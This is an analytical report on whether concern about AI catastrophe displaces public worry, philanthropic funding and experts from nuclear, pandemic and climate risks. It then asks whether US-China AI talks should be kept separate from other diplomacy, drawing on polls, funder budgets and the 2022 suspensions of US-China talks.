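A sudden rise in fear of nuclear war similarly did little to reduce worry about other dangers. In January 2022 the polling company YouGov asked British people for the most likely causes of human extinction, and 43% included nuclear war. After Russia invaded Ukraine, 61% did. If worry were a fixed pool, other causes would have lost about 18 points between them, but climate change fell only from 42% to 41% and the rest barely changed.

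*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. People's capacity for worry may be more limited when the new danger is close and personal, as a war is for people living through it. For most people, AI catastrophe is still a danger they read about, so the British reaction to the invasion of Ukraine is probably the better comparison.

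### Do warnings of AI catastrophe distract people?

The best experiments on AI test the narrower claim that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Critics of AI safety campaigns often make this claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 and included 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the United States.

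Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about AI catastrophe, another about AI's immediate harms and a third about its benefits. A fourth group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

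The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average answer compared with seeing no headlines. A dash means the article gives no figure.

| Question | Scale | February | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could AI cause a catastrophe? | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Could AI cause immediate harms? | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| How likely are the immediate harms? | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
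| How great would their impact be? | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second were clearly different from zero. The headlines therefore made catastrophe seem more possible without consistently reducing concern about present harms.

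The 0.42-point fall is the only real sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. The larger June study did not replicate it. That study's results are consistent with a true fall of at most about 0.2 points, which is small on a ten-point scale.

These experiments did not test whether warnings about AI reduce concern about pandemics, climate change or nuclear war, and their results may not apply to those dangers. Headlines about AI catastrophe slightly raised concern about AI's immediate harms, perhaps because they kept readers thinking about AI. They would not necessarily raise concern about a flu pandemic. But many warnings compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a well-known statement by AI scientists and executives did in May 2023, so they could remind people of those dangers.

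Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important other societal issues were, but the article reports no result for that question. Their data are public, so another researcher could look at the answers fairly easily. A better test would be to repeat the experiment with separate questions about pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons, and to ask them again a few weeks later. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, so the experiment is weak evidence of how months of alarming news would affect people.

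### What polls show about several dangers together

Until recently, AI ranked well below the older dangers when pollsters asked about the end of humanity.

| Poll | What it measured | Nuclear | Climate | Pandemic | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, US, 2023 | At least somewhat concerned that it could end humanity | 66% | 52% | 53% | Fifth of nine |
| Rethink Priorities, UK, 2024 | Named it, without a list, as a likely cause of extinction | 42% | 58% | 37% | 9% |
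| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Chose it among up to three likely causes of extinction | 55% | 34% | 26% | 16% |

The rows differ mostly because the surveys used different kinds of questions. YouGov asked about each danger separately in 2023, so people could be concerned about all of them. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked people to come up with the dangers on their own, so its figures depend partly on what was on their minds. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allowed only three choices, so someone who added AI might have to leave out another danger, even if they were as worried about it as before.

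Despite this limit, comparing age groups in the 2025 poll shows little sign that worry about AI reduces concern about other dangers. Adults under 30 were the most likely to choose AI (21%), nuclear war (61%) and climate change (49%). Party mattered far more for climate change, which 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose. Worry about AI cannot explain this 44-point gap, because only 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI.

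Chapman University's annual survey of American fears measures each fear separately, so it is better suited to tracking changes. The share of people who feared AI replacing workers rose from 46.8% in *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) to 49.2% in *Wave 11* (2025). The share who feared climate change affecting where they live also rose, from 38.4% to 41.5%, and fear of biological warfare hardly changed. These changes are small and cover only one year, but they don't fit the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, which would mean that other fears fall as fear of AI rises.

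According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), two AI fears entered Chapman's top ten for the first time in 2026. Harm to the political process came third, just behind another world war, and harm to the economy came seventh. News coverage emphasised the ranking. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) pointed out that fear of AI had overtaken fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill. But a ranking can't show that one fear reduced another. If a survey includes several AI dangers and people fear them all, climate change can drop several places even if nobody fears it less.

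Chapman also collected its data in the spring, before a series of warnings from people in the AI industry that September. In a poll taken after the warnings, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. The questions differed, so the higher figure does not show that concern was still rising.

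YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. Liberals are also the Americans most concerned about climate change, so the trend offers a useful test of whether worry about AI reduces that concern. If people can only worry so much, liberals' concern about climate change should have fallen since 2023, and conservatives' concern should not have fallen for that reason.

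None of these autumn figures shows how concern about the other dangers changed. *Existential threats*, published by The Elders, a group of former leaders, describes an August 2024 survey that asked 10,659 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the United States about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. The survey would be well worth repeating with the same questions, to see whether concern about the other three had fallen in countries where people have become more worried about AI.

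Pollsters also treat the dangers as more separate than they are. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to design a virus is worried about AI and a pandemic at once, and could reasonably support diplomacy on both.

### Why ministries and newspapers may behave differently

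Worrying about four dangers takes no more time than worrying about three, but a front page has room for only a few stories, and leaders can take up only a few subjects at a time. News coverage and government work may therefore be more like the attention that fell in 2020 than the worry that held steady.

Attention also affects how much pressure politicians notice. Suppose 1,000 voters are equally worried about climate change and nuclear war, and each writes one letter a year to the same member of parliament about whichever danger was last in the news. The member receives 500 letters about each. The next year AI takes up half the news, and the voters become just as worried about it. The member now receives 500 letters about AI and 250 about each of the others. The number of letters about climate change has halved, although a pollster would find that nobody had become less worried about it.

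*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, makes a similar distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that worry about AI does not distract individuals from other dangers, but as leaving open the effect of that worry on funding, expertise and what regulators choose to work on.

However, governments can act on a danger even when the public is paying it little attention. In December 2020, when Americans were sharing few climate stories, EU leaders raised their target for cutting emissions by 2030 from 40% to at least 55%. Officials had begun preparing the change before the pandemic. Covid-19 did delay that year's UN climate conference by a year and the NPT review conference by more than two, but mainly because delegates could not meet safely.

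If a newspaper or ministry does more on AI and less on another danger, that alone doesn't show that one change caused the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises this problem with the claim that talk of catastrophe draws investment into AI and so distracts from its present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about catastrophe. Similarly, an editor might have moved a climate reporter to AI because readers were alarmed about AI, or because a new government had abandoned climate policy and left less to report.

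## Does AI take money and experts from other catastrophic risks?

AI probably hasn't taken much money from work on nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. Private funding for nuclear work fell for reasons that predate the AI boom, and disputes over the WHO, foreign aid and UN dues explain the largest public cuts. Private money for biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous outbreaks, has grown alongside money for AI and partly because of it. AI seems to have displaced other risks only at a few small funds that used to cover several. Whether AI has drawn experts away from other risks is much less certain, because nobody seems to have counted how many have changed fields.

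### The crowding-out ratio

The crowding-out ratio is the amount by which other funding falls below what it would otherwise have been, divided by the rise in AI funding. Suppose other work would have received $100 but receives $90, while AI funding rises by $40. The ratio is 10/40, or 0.25, so each extra dollar for AI displaced 25 cents of funding for other work.

The 100 is hard to estimate because nobody can observe it. In each row below, other work receives 90 and AI funding rises by 40.

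| What other work would have received | Ratio | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.25 | AI displaced some of it |
| 90 | 0 | AI made no difference |
| 80 | −0.25 | AI brought money in |

Comparing spending with last year's budget doesn't show which row is right. If funding for other work fell from 100 to 90, it might have fallen that far without AI. If it rose from 80 to 90, it might have risen to 100 without AI. If a donor was about to fund work on nuclear weapons but chose AI instead, no budget would show a cut. The best available evidence is therefore the reasons funders give and whether the cuts came before or after the money for AI.

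### Why the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear work

The clearest loss of private money came when the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, left nuclear work. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, it gave the field $100 million between 2015 and 2020, and then a final $30 million. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put all private nuclear funding at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, just under a third. MacArthur estimated its own share at about 45%. The two estimates probably differ because they count different grants, but on either one, a small field lost a large share of its private funding. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* says that MacArthur supplied $400,000 of the association's $1.6 million budget.

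MacArthur dates the decision to the end of 2020 in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. Its programme aimed to eliminate stockpiles of material that could be used in weapons. An outside evaluation that year found that the programme's grantees had achieved significant results, but it found no "line-of-sight" to the programme's goals, which included a negotiated agreement on the material by 2030. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater give the same reason on behalf of the foundation's staff and do not mention AI.

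Critics of MacArthur's decision don't blame AI either. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Krepon complained that the foundation's new leadership was turning to homelessness, another problem that no foundation will solve by a deadline. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* lists four large programmes that MacArthur closed within a few years, which also suggests a general change of strategy.

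In October 2025, MacArthur joined nine other foundations in a five-year, $500 million AI initiative. The initiative covers democracy, education, culture, work and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. In February 2026, MacArthur announced $10 million of its own grants for the initiative. But it had decided to leave nuclear work nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the crowding-out ratio for that exit is close to zero. AI may still make MacArthur less likely to return to nuclear work, because the foundation has also chosen AI and the workforce as the subject of a large new programme.

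The decline in nuclear funding began even earlier. The number of American foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994, according to a count cited by Persbo and Seyle (2025) in *Reclaiming Relevance*. They suggest that funders saw arms control as stalled, doubted how much private money had helped end the Cold War, and became more interested in civil wars and terrorism.

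### Funders that pay for several risks

Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the largest private funder of AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from AI. It also funds biosecurity, so it has to decide how much to give each. The figures below come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The percentages are calculated from those figures.

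| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 15% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 16% |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by September | About 13%, on incomplete figures |

Coefficient's AI funding rose by $183 million between 2024 and 2025. A crowding-out ratio of 0.25 would imply that, without that growth, biosecurity funding would have reached about $111 million in 2025, nearly four times the 2024 amount, which I find hard to believe.

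Worry about AI may well increase funding for other catastrophic risks overall. When Coefficient Giving invited biosecurity proposals in 2026, one reason it gave was that AI could make new biological weapons easier to develop. Some of the new biosecurity money therefore exists because of worry about AI. But the invitation was for work on engineered threats, so it would do little to help negotiators trying to arrange the sharing of flu samples and vaccines.

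Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) comes closest to describing a trade-off. It says the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions", although nearly every fund would have a larger budget in 2026. Coefficient has traditionally moved money to wherever the next dollar would do the most good. If its total budget were flat, that method could lead it to cut biosecurity funding if AI came to look more urgent. So far the total has grown fast enough to avoid this. Coefficient's largest donors are giving more, and it expects the AI boom to produce new philanthropists.

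No large funder appears to have said that it moved money from nuclear weapons or biosecurity to AI. The nearest case is a small fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported work on pandemics as well as AI. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that it closed in August 2026 and that its parent organisation replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund recorded only $1.2 million in grants in 2025, down from $5–6 million a year. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over certain kinds of grant, and much of its remaining money went to existing applicants. Still, small pandemic projects now have one fewer place to apply.

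Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is also closing a mixed fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund. But it has kept a separate fund for nuclear weapons, and entered the nuclear field just as MacArthur was leaving. In 2022 Longview expected to give about $10 million a year to nuclear work, which Toma thought would reduce the eventual funding gap from $15 million to about $5 million. Manifund estimates that Longview gave over $75 million in 2025, including more than $60 million to AI safety. A funder that gives mostly to AI therefore replaced part of the nuclear funding that MacArthur, a general foundation, withdrew.

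The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, divides its money much less evenly. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of the fund's $34 million went to AI in 2025 and 7% to biosecurity. We can't tell from one year's split whether AI drew money away from other risks. In 2026 the fund nearly doubled its main round and added a separate round of $2–4 million for climate change, which suggests that it isn't abandoning other risks.

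The OpenAI Foundation, a newer non-profit with a large stake in the company OpenAI, includes natural outbreaks among the dangers it wants society to prepare for. It gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a non-profit building an early warning system for new pathogens. This is new money for pandemic work, and it came from wealth that AI created.

The grant also creates an awkward dependence, because another part of SecureBio tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. SecureBio's *Building a three-day early warning* says the grant will not influence those tests and that the foundation agrees. That may be true, but a biosecurity organisation that got most of its income from AI money would find it harder to publish a damaging result.

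Most private AI safety money funds work unrelated to diplomacy. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation for technical research. Astralis, a foundation that supports international cooperation on AI in Asia, among other things, planned to raise about $100 million in 2026 for all its work. If AI safety did take money from other causes, diplomacy would account for only a small part of the loss.

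### Public budgets

AI safety institutes are small compared with the older international bodies, and the two have very different sources of money.

| Budget | Amount | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, 2023 | £100 million | New |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Up to $10 million | New |
| WHO core programmes, 2026–27 | $4.2 billion | 21% below the original proposal |
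| UN regular budget, 2026 | $3.45 billion | Down from $3.72 billion in 2025 |
| UN climate secretariat's core budget, 2026–27 | €81.5 million | Up 10% |

The WHO reduced its planned budget mainly because the United States, its largest donor, was leaving and other rich countries were cutting aid. Even if the United States had funded its entire AI institute with money meant for the WHO, that would account for less than 1% of the $1.1 billion gap between the WHO's original proposal and its final budget.

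The UN's regular budget, which funds its disarmament office among other things, shrank because members, above all the United States, had not paid their dues, and the Secretary-General responded with a programme of cuts. Devex's *Money Matters* says the UN budget was shrinking well before Trump. The UN's part-time AI panel is very unlikely to cost enough to account for a cut of about $270 million.

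The climate secretariat is an exception, because governments agreed to raise its core budget in June 2025, when AI diplomacy was already well under way. But approving a budget doesn't guarantee that governments will pay it, and the United States had stopped paying its share.

Governments sometimes say openly that they are cutting one budget to fund another. In February 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that foreign aid would fall from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for defence. Aid supports a good deal of work on health and climate, so by the government's own account money was diverted from that kind of work, but it went to the armed forces rather than to AI. Britain also has one of the best-funded AI safety institutes, and someone who saw only the institute's growth and the aid cut could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI had taken the money.

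There is a stronger case that AI has displaced other science in the United States. Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* quotes advice that researchers outside the areas the administration favours, such as AI and quantum information, should be ready to change direction to keep their funding. A virologist or climate scientist could lose funding this way. But the administration favours AI as an industry and a source of national strength, and presumably would even if there were no talks on AI's dangers.

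### Do experts leave for AI?

Experts are harder to replace than money. A foundation can restore a grant within a year, but training someone who understands missile defences or virus surveillance takes much longer.

Toma predicted with "very high confidence" that MacArthur's exit would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) supports part of this. Nearly half of the ten core organisations studied had found some replacement money, but most still worried about whether they could continue as before. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The evaluation does not report where they went. Some may have moved to AI, but they would have had reason to leave even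 without jobs in AI.

AI companies can outbid charities. Coefficient's chief executive writes that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a large AI company. Those remarks are about grantmakers, but a biologist who can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon probably has similar options. A biologist who took such a job would still work on biological risk, but for a company, perhaps in secret, and with less time to advise a health ministry.

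Some AI organisations are also bringing people into biosecurity. BlueDot Impact began in 2022 by training people for AI safety. It now offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, according to Manifund. BlueDot also publishes a list of projects it would like someone to start, and in November 2026 all ten were in biosecurity.

At least one person has moved from AI policy to nuclear weapons policy. Matthew Gentzel, who helps run Longview Philanthropy's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, previously did policy research with OpenAI and worked for the US government's commission on AI. His colleague Carl Robichaud led nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York for more than a decade and now does similar work at Longview. Two careers are weak evidence about a whole field, but they show that AI money can pay for nuclear posts.

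Nuclear money also pays for work on AI. The Carnegie Corporation, the largest nuclear funder since MacArthur withdrew, announced seven grants for research on new technology in *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). One gave the Arms Control Association $500,000 to work with a European security network and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment on safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations. Carnegie has also funded a fellowship that sends people to bootcamps in Silicon Valley and gives them mentors from both fields.

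Such projects take some of the time that nuclear specialists could have spent on warhead limits. I would not count most of this as a loss, because a faulty AI system in a missile warning centre is a nuclear danger too. It would be a loss if applicants had to mention AI to get any funding for nuclear work. That has not happened at Carnegie. It followed the technology grants with $8.2 million for 20 organisations in January 2026, including money to train new specialists and improve news coverage of nuclear weapons.

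### Why a very small ratio could still hurt

Manifund lists amounts that add up to roughly $570 million for AI safety in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. These totals include some double counting and guesses, but the rise is probably more than $1 billion. Toma expected private nuclear funding to settle at about $42 million a year after the MacArthur Foundation left the field. If nuclear work lost only two cents for every extra dollar given to AI safety, a $1.3 billion rise in AI safety funding would reduce nuclear funding by $26 million, more than half of the field's private income.

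AI has not visibly taken money or experts from other catastrophic risks. In April 2025, Carnegie, Longview and two other funders started a joint fund for nuclear work, with $10.2 million for its first two years. Robichaud told Axios that people might look back on this as the moment the field revived (*Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). The Global Challenges Foundation, which works on several catastrophic risks including military AI, joined the fund in January 2026.

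The joint fund is still very small compared with demand. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the fund chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications and gave them a total of $5.44 million. Longview says that proposals worth more than $68 million were promising. About 5% of the rise in AI safety funding would have paid for all the promising proposals that were not funded.

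## Should AI talks be tied to other risks or kept apart?

The United States and China should probably keep their AI talks formally separate from talks on other subjects, but let officials who work on closely related risks share definitions, equipment and a few staff. Linking subjects lets governments trade concessions across them, and tying a weak agreement to a strong one can sometimes save the weak one. But a dispute over any one subject can then stop work on all of them. Separation only partly prevents this, because a government can suspend unrelated talks in protest.

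### Eight channels in August 2022

On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, the Chinese government cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States: between regional commanders, on defence policy and on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal immigration, criminal legal assistance, transnational crime and narcotics (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

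Washington probably wanted most of these talks more than Beijing did. Americans were dying from fentanyl made with Chinese chemicals, for example, and the Pentagon had long asked for more contact with Chinese commanders. The list did not include trade talks, which mattered a great deal to China. A government that suspends talks hurts the other side most, and itself least, when only the other side cares much about them.

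Most of the channels took more than a year to recover.

| Channel | First clear sign of recovery | Approximate gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate | Biden and Xi agreed to resume talks, November 2022 | 3 months |
| Defence policy | Talks in Washington, January 2024 | 17 months |
| Narcotics | First meeting of a new working group, January 2024 | 18 months |
| Safety at sea | Meeting in Honolulu, April 2024 | 20 months |
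| Illegal immigration | Large deportation flight to China, June 2024 | 23 months |
| Regional commanders | Video call, September 2024 | 25 months |

Legal assistance and work on other transnational crime have no equally clear restart date.

The US made its clearest concession in return for cooperation on narcotics. In November 2023 it lifted the trade restrictions it had imposed in 2020 on a Chinese police forensic institute over alleged abuses of Uyghurs. Military talks resumed without any public American concession. Beijing had refused a meeting of defence ministers while its own minister, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions, but that obstacle disappeared when Xi's government removed Li in October 2023.

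So a suspension that began over Taiwan helped China win a concession over Xinjiang. Once a government has stopped cooperating, it can demand concessions in return for resuming, even ones unrelated to the original dispute.

### Arms control in July 2024

China and the United States held only one round of arms control talks, in November 2023, before China called off the next. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists four American arms sales to Taiwan approved between that round and the cancellation, together worth about $1 billion. They included spare parts for fighter aircraft and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions. Congress had also set aside $2 billion to help Taiwan buy weapons.

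On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry said US weapons sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for nuclear arms talks, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The ministry's spokesperson, Lin Jian, said China would stay in contact on arms control if Washington respected its "core interests" and created the necessary conditions.

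China had little to lose by stopping the talks, because it did not want to discuss its growing arsenal. The arms sales to Taiwan gave it a respectable reason to stop, but it might have found another reason if Washington had made no sales that year.

Biden and Xi still issued the Lima statement, under the heading of AI, four months after the July suspension of arms control talks. If the two governments had made AI part of those talks, the suspension would have covered it too. This is the best evidence for separate talks, though it is only one case and an easy one.

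The bilateral arms control talks had not visibly resumed by autumn 2026. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October the Trump administration was pushing for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites. On 15 October the Chinese embassy in Washington said that arms control talks were possible if the United States created the conditions and respected China's key interests (Sputnik, *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件*, 2026). Lin had taken almost exactly the same position two years earlier. The three-way nuclear dialogue promised in Shenzhen in November may replace the lost talks. The Shenzhen declaration does not mention Taiwan, and if China received anything for agreeing to it, that has not been made public.

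### Two views of cooperation

Chinese officials hold that cooperation on any subject depends on the whole relationship. Wang Yi made the best-known version of this point when he compared climate cooperation to an oasis in a desert. The position is partly a bargaining tactic, but it also rests on a serious argument. An article in China-US Focus says that Americans emphasise managing crises after they start, while China wants the United States not to provoke them. On this view, a good crisis line could encourage the United States to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China.

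The Biden administration held that rivals should work on shared dangers despite their other disagreements. After the 2022 suspensions, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that stopping climate talks punished the whole world, especially poorer countries, not just the United States. In 2024, State Department spokesperson Matthew Miller said that tying arms control to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability", as Liang reports.

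Neither government has been consistent about tying issues together or keeping them apart. China has continued to trade with the United States despite many quarrels over Taiwan. In December 2025 Washington approved about $11 billion of arms sales to the island, roughly ten times the total that Beijing had objected to in 2024. Five months later, Xi agreed to restart the AI talks. On the American side, Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing in February 2023 because a Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the United States, and in 2025 Trump put tariffs on Chinese goods explicitly to get more help against fentanyl.

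The American position is better for the world, since a virus or a faulty missile warning is just as dangerous during a dispute over Taiwan. But it had a weakness as a negotiating position, because it offered China nothing in return for agreeing to separate the subjects on which Washington wanted help from those on which it was applying pressure.

### How separation worked in 2026

The Trump administration has the same officials negotiating AI and trade, but has kept one large dispute out of the talks. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI incidents in New York in September, with tariffs on the same agenda. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

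The AI talks have since survived two disputes about AI. In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry protested strongly, but in the same statement it said it hoped Washington would "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism" (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

The US chip rule of 16 November was a harder test. It required licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which could be intermediaries for Chinese-linked buyers. China's foreign ministry called this "typical economic coercion" and said it broke the two sides' understandings (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China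 strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Three days after the rule came out, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit promised more cooperation on AI (China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026)).

This is encouraging, but both presidents wanted a friendly summit, and Beijing wanted Trump's help in restraining the officials behind the new controls. Separation has not yet been tested in a year when the leaders were on bad terms. The trade truce comes up for extension on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, Bessent and He Lifeng will be running both the trade fight and the AI dialogue, and either might cancel an AI meeting over a tariff dispute.

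Leaving out chips keeps the most difficult subject out of the talks, but China may then ask why it should report its accidents to a government that is trying to slow down its AI industry. Tsinghua CISS, the centre that holds unofficial talks with Brookings, warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments bring their policies closer to their stated aims.

### What survives a crisis

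Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested several kinds of cooperation at once. The International Space Station kept operating. Russian engines help to hold it in orbit and American solar panels supply electricity to the Russian section, so neither country could easily leave without endangering its own crew. In the fifth month of the war, the two countries' space agencies agreed to fly each other's astronauts. By then the European Space Agency had suspended a Mars rover mission with Russia, a few months before the planned launch. That mission was also peaceful space science, but it had no crew who depended on both sides.

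New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them restart, complaining that sanctions made travel harder for its own inspectors. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Nothing in the treaty tied it to Ukraine, but this formal separation did not keep the inspections going. Yet Russia said it would keep to the limits on warheads and continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. A government gives up little by announcing its launches, and if it stops, it risks having a test mistaken for an attack.

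India and Pakistan offer a similar contrast. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, including in January 2026, eight months after fighting each other. But in April 2025 India suspended a treaty on sharing the Indus rivers that had survived three wars. An agreement that has lasted through earlier crises therefore may not last through the next one.

Cooperation seems to last when stopping it would quickly hurt whoever stopped it, or when it is so routine and takes so little effort that stopping it would achieve nothing. Regular AI incident notices could belong to the second group. Inspections of data centres would be closer to the New START inspections. Unfortunately, the demanding steps that should build the most trust are also the most vulnerable to suspension.

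Crisis lines also take little to set up, but the US–China ones have a poor record. The two countries announced a secure line between their presidents in April 1998, according to War on the Rocks. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) recounts that Chinese leaders left American calls unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The line between the defence ministries went unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the balloon dispute, although China never formally suspended it. A crisis line is evidently no use if one side sees answering it as a concession.

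### An AI line joined to the existing crisis lines

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) proposes a hotline for incidents involving civilian or military AI, or an explicit agreement to discuss them on existing hotlines. If an American drone lost contact with its swarm in the South China Sea and began behaving oddly, the US military could tell China's military that the behaviour was unintended. Ruhl would also consider advance notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI.

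Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular meetings to agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards, modelled on the talks on safety at sea. It would also adapt existing defence channels for incidents involving military AI in the physical world, so that the officers who would have to deal with such an incident would be discussing AI. The talks on safety at sea are a reasonable model for how to run meetings, but they were among the eight channels halted in 2022 and took about 20 months to resume, so they are a poor model for keeping talks going during a dispute.

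Elmgren and Koh prefer a narrow, voluntary communication line between civilian agencies, because they think military institutions are more sensitive to political shocks. The State Department would run the American end with technical help from the government's AI standards centre, and the foreign ministry and the internet regulator could run the Chinese end. The line would cover accidents, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups, but not attacks attributed to either government. Routine exchanges would keep it working. Another reason not to rely on the defence line is that it needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

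A separate civilian line looks like the better choice, but its main gap is that it would not cover faults in military systems, where AI poses the most direct risk of nuclear war. The two governments could close part of that gap by using the same short incident form on the civilian and defence lines, and by naming an officer to receive a copy of any alert with military implications. The State Department already staffs a centre for nuclear notifications, led by a diplomat and traditionally with a military deputy, and an AI desk could share its equipment. The civilian line could then continue even if China stopped answering the defence line.

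Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They think the best safeguard against this is for both governments to see roughly equal danger. Events in 2022 support this, since most of the channels China closed were ones that Washington wanted more than Beijing did.

### A joint agenda on AI and biological misuse

Plans for joint work on biological misuse are less developed. After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two countries would soon discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and Trump mentioned guardrails that may have included biological risks, according to Elmgren and Koh. The two governments could start modestly by describing how each tests whether a model would help a beginner make a pathogen, and by comparing their rules for companies that sell DNA.

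Neither government wants terrorists to have such a weapon, so neither would be doing the other a favour. Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies set a precedent in 2021, when relations were bad, by producing biosecurity guidelines for scientists. The main danger is that detailed test results could help someone make a weapon, so the exchange would have to focus on methods and general findings.

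Adding outbreak reporting and virus samples to this agenda would be a mistake. They have little to do with AI models, and they would bring in the dispute over the origins of Covid-19. Including them would also let either government punish the other by withholding information that doctors everywhere need quickly. A few months without news of a dangerous flu strain could be disastrous, much worse than the loss of an exchange about model testing.

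### AI within nuclear risk reduction talks

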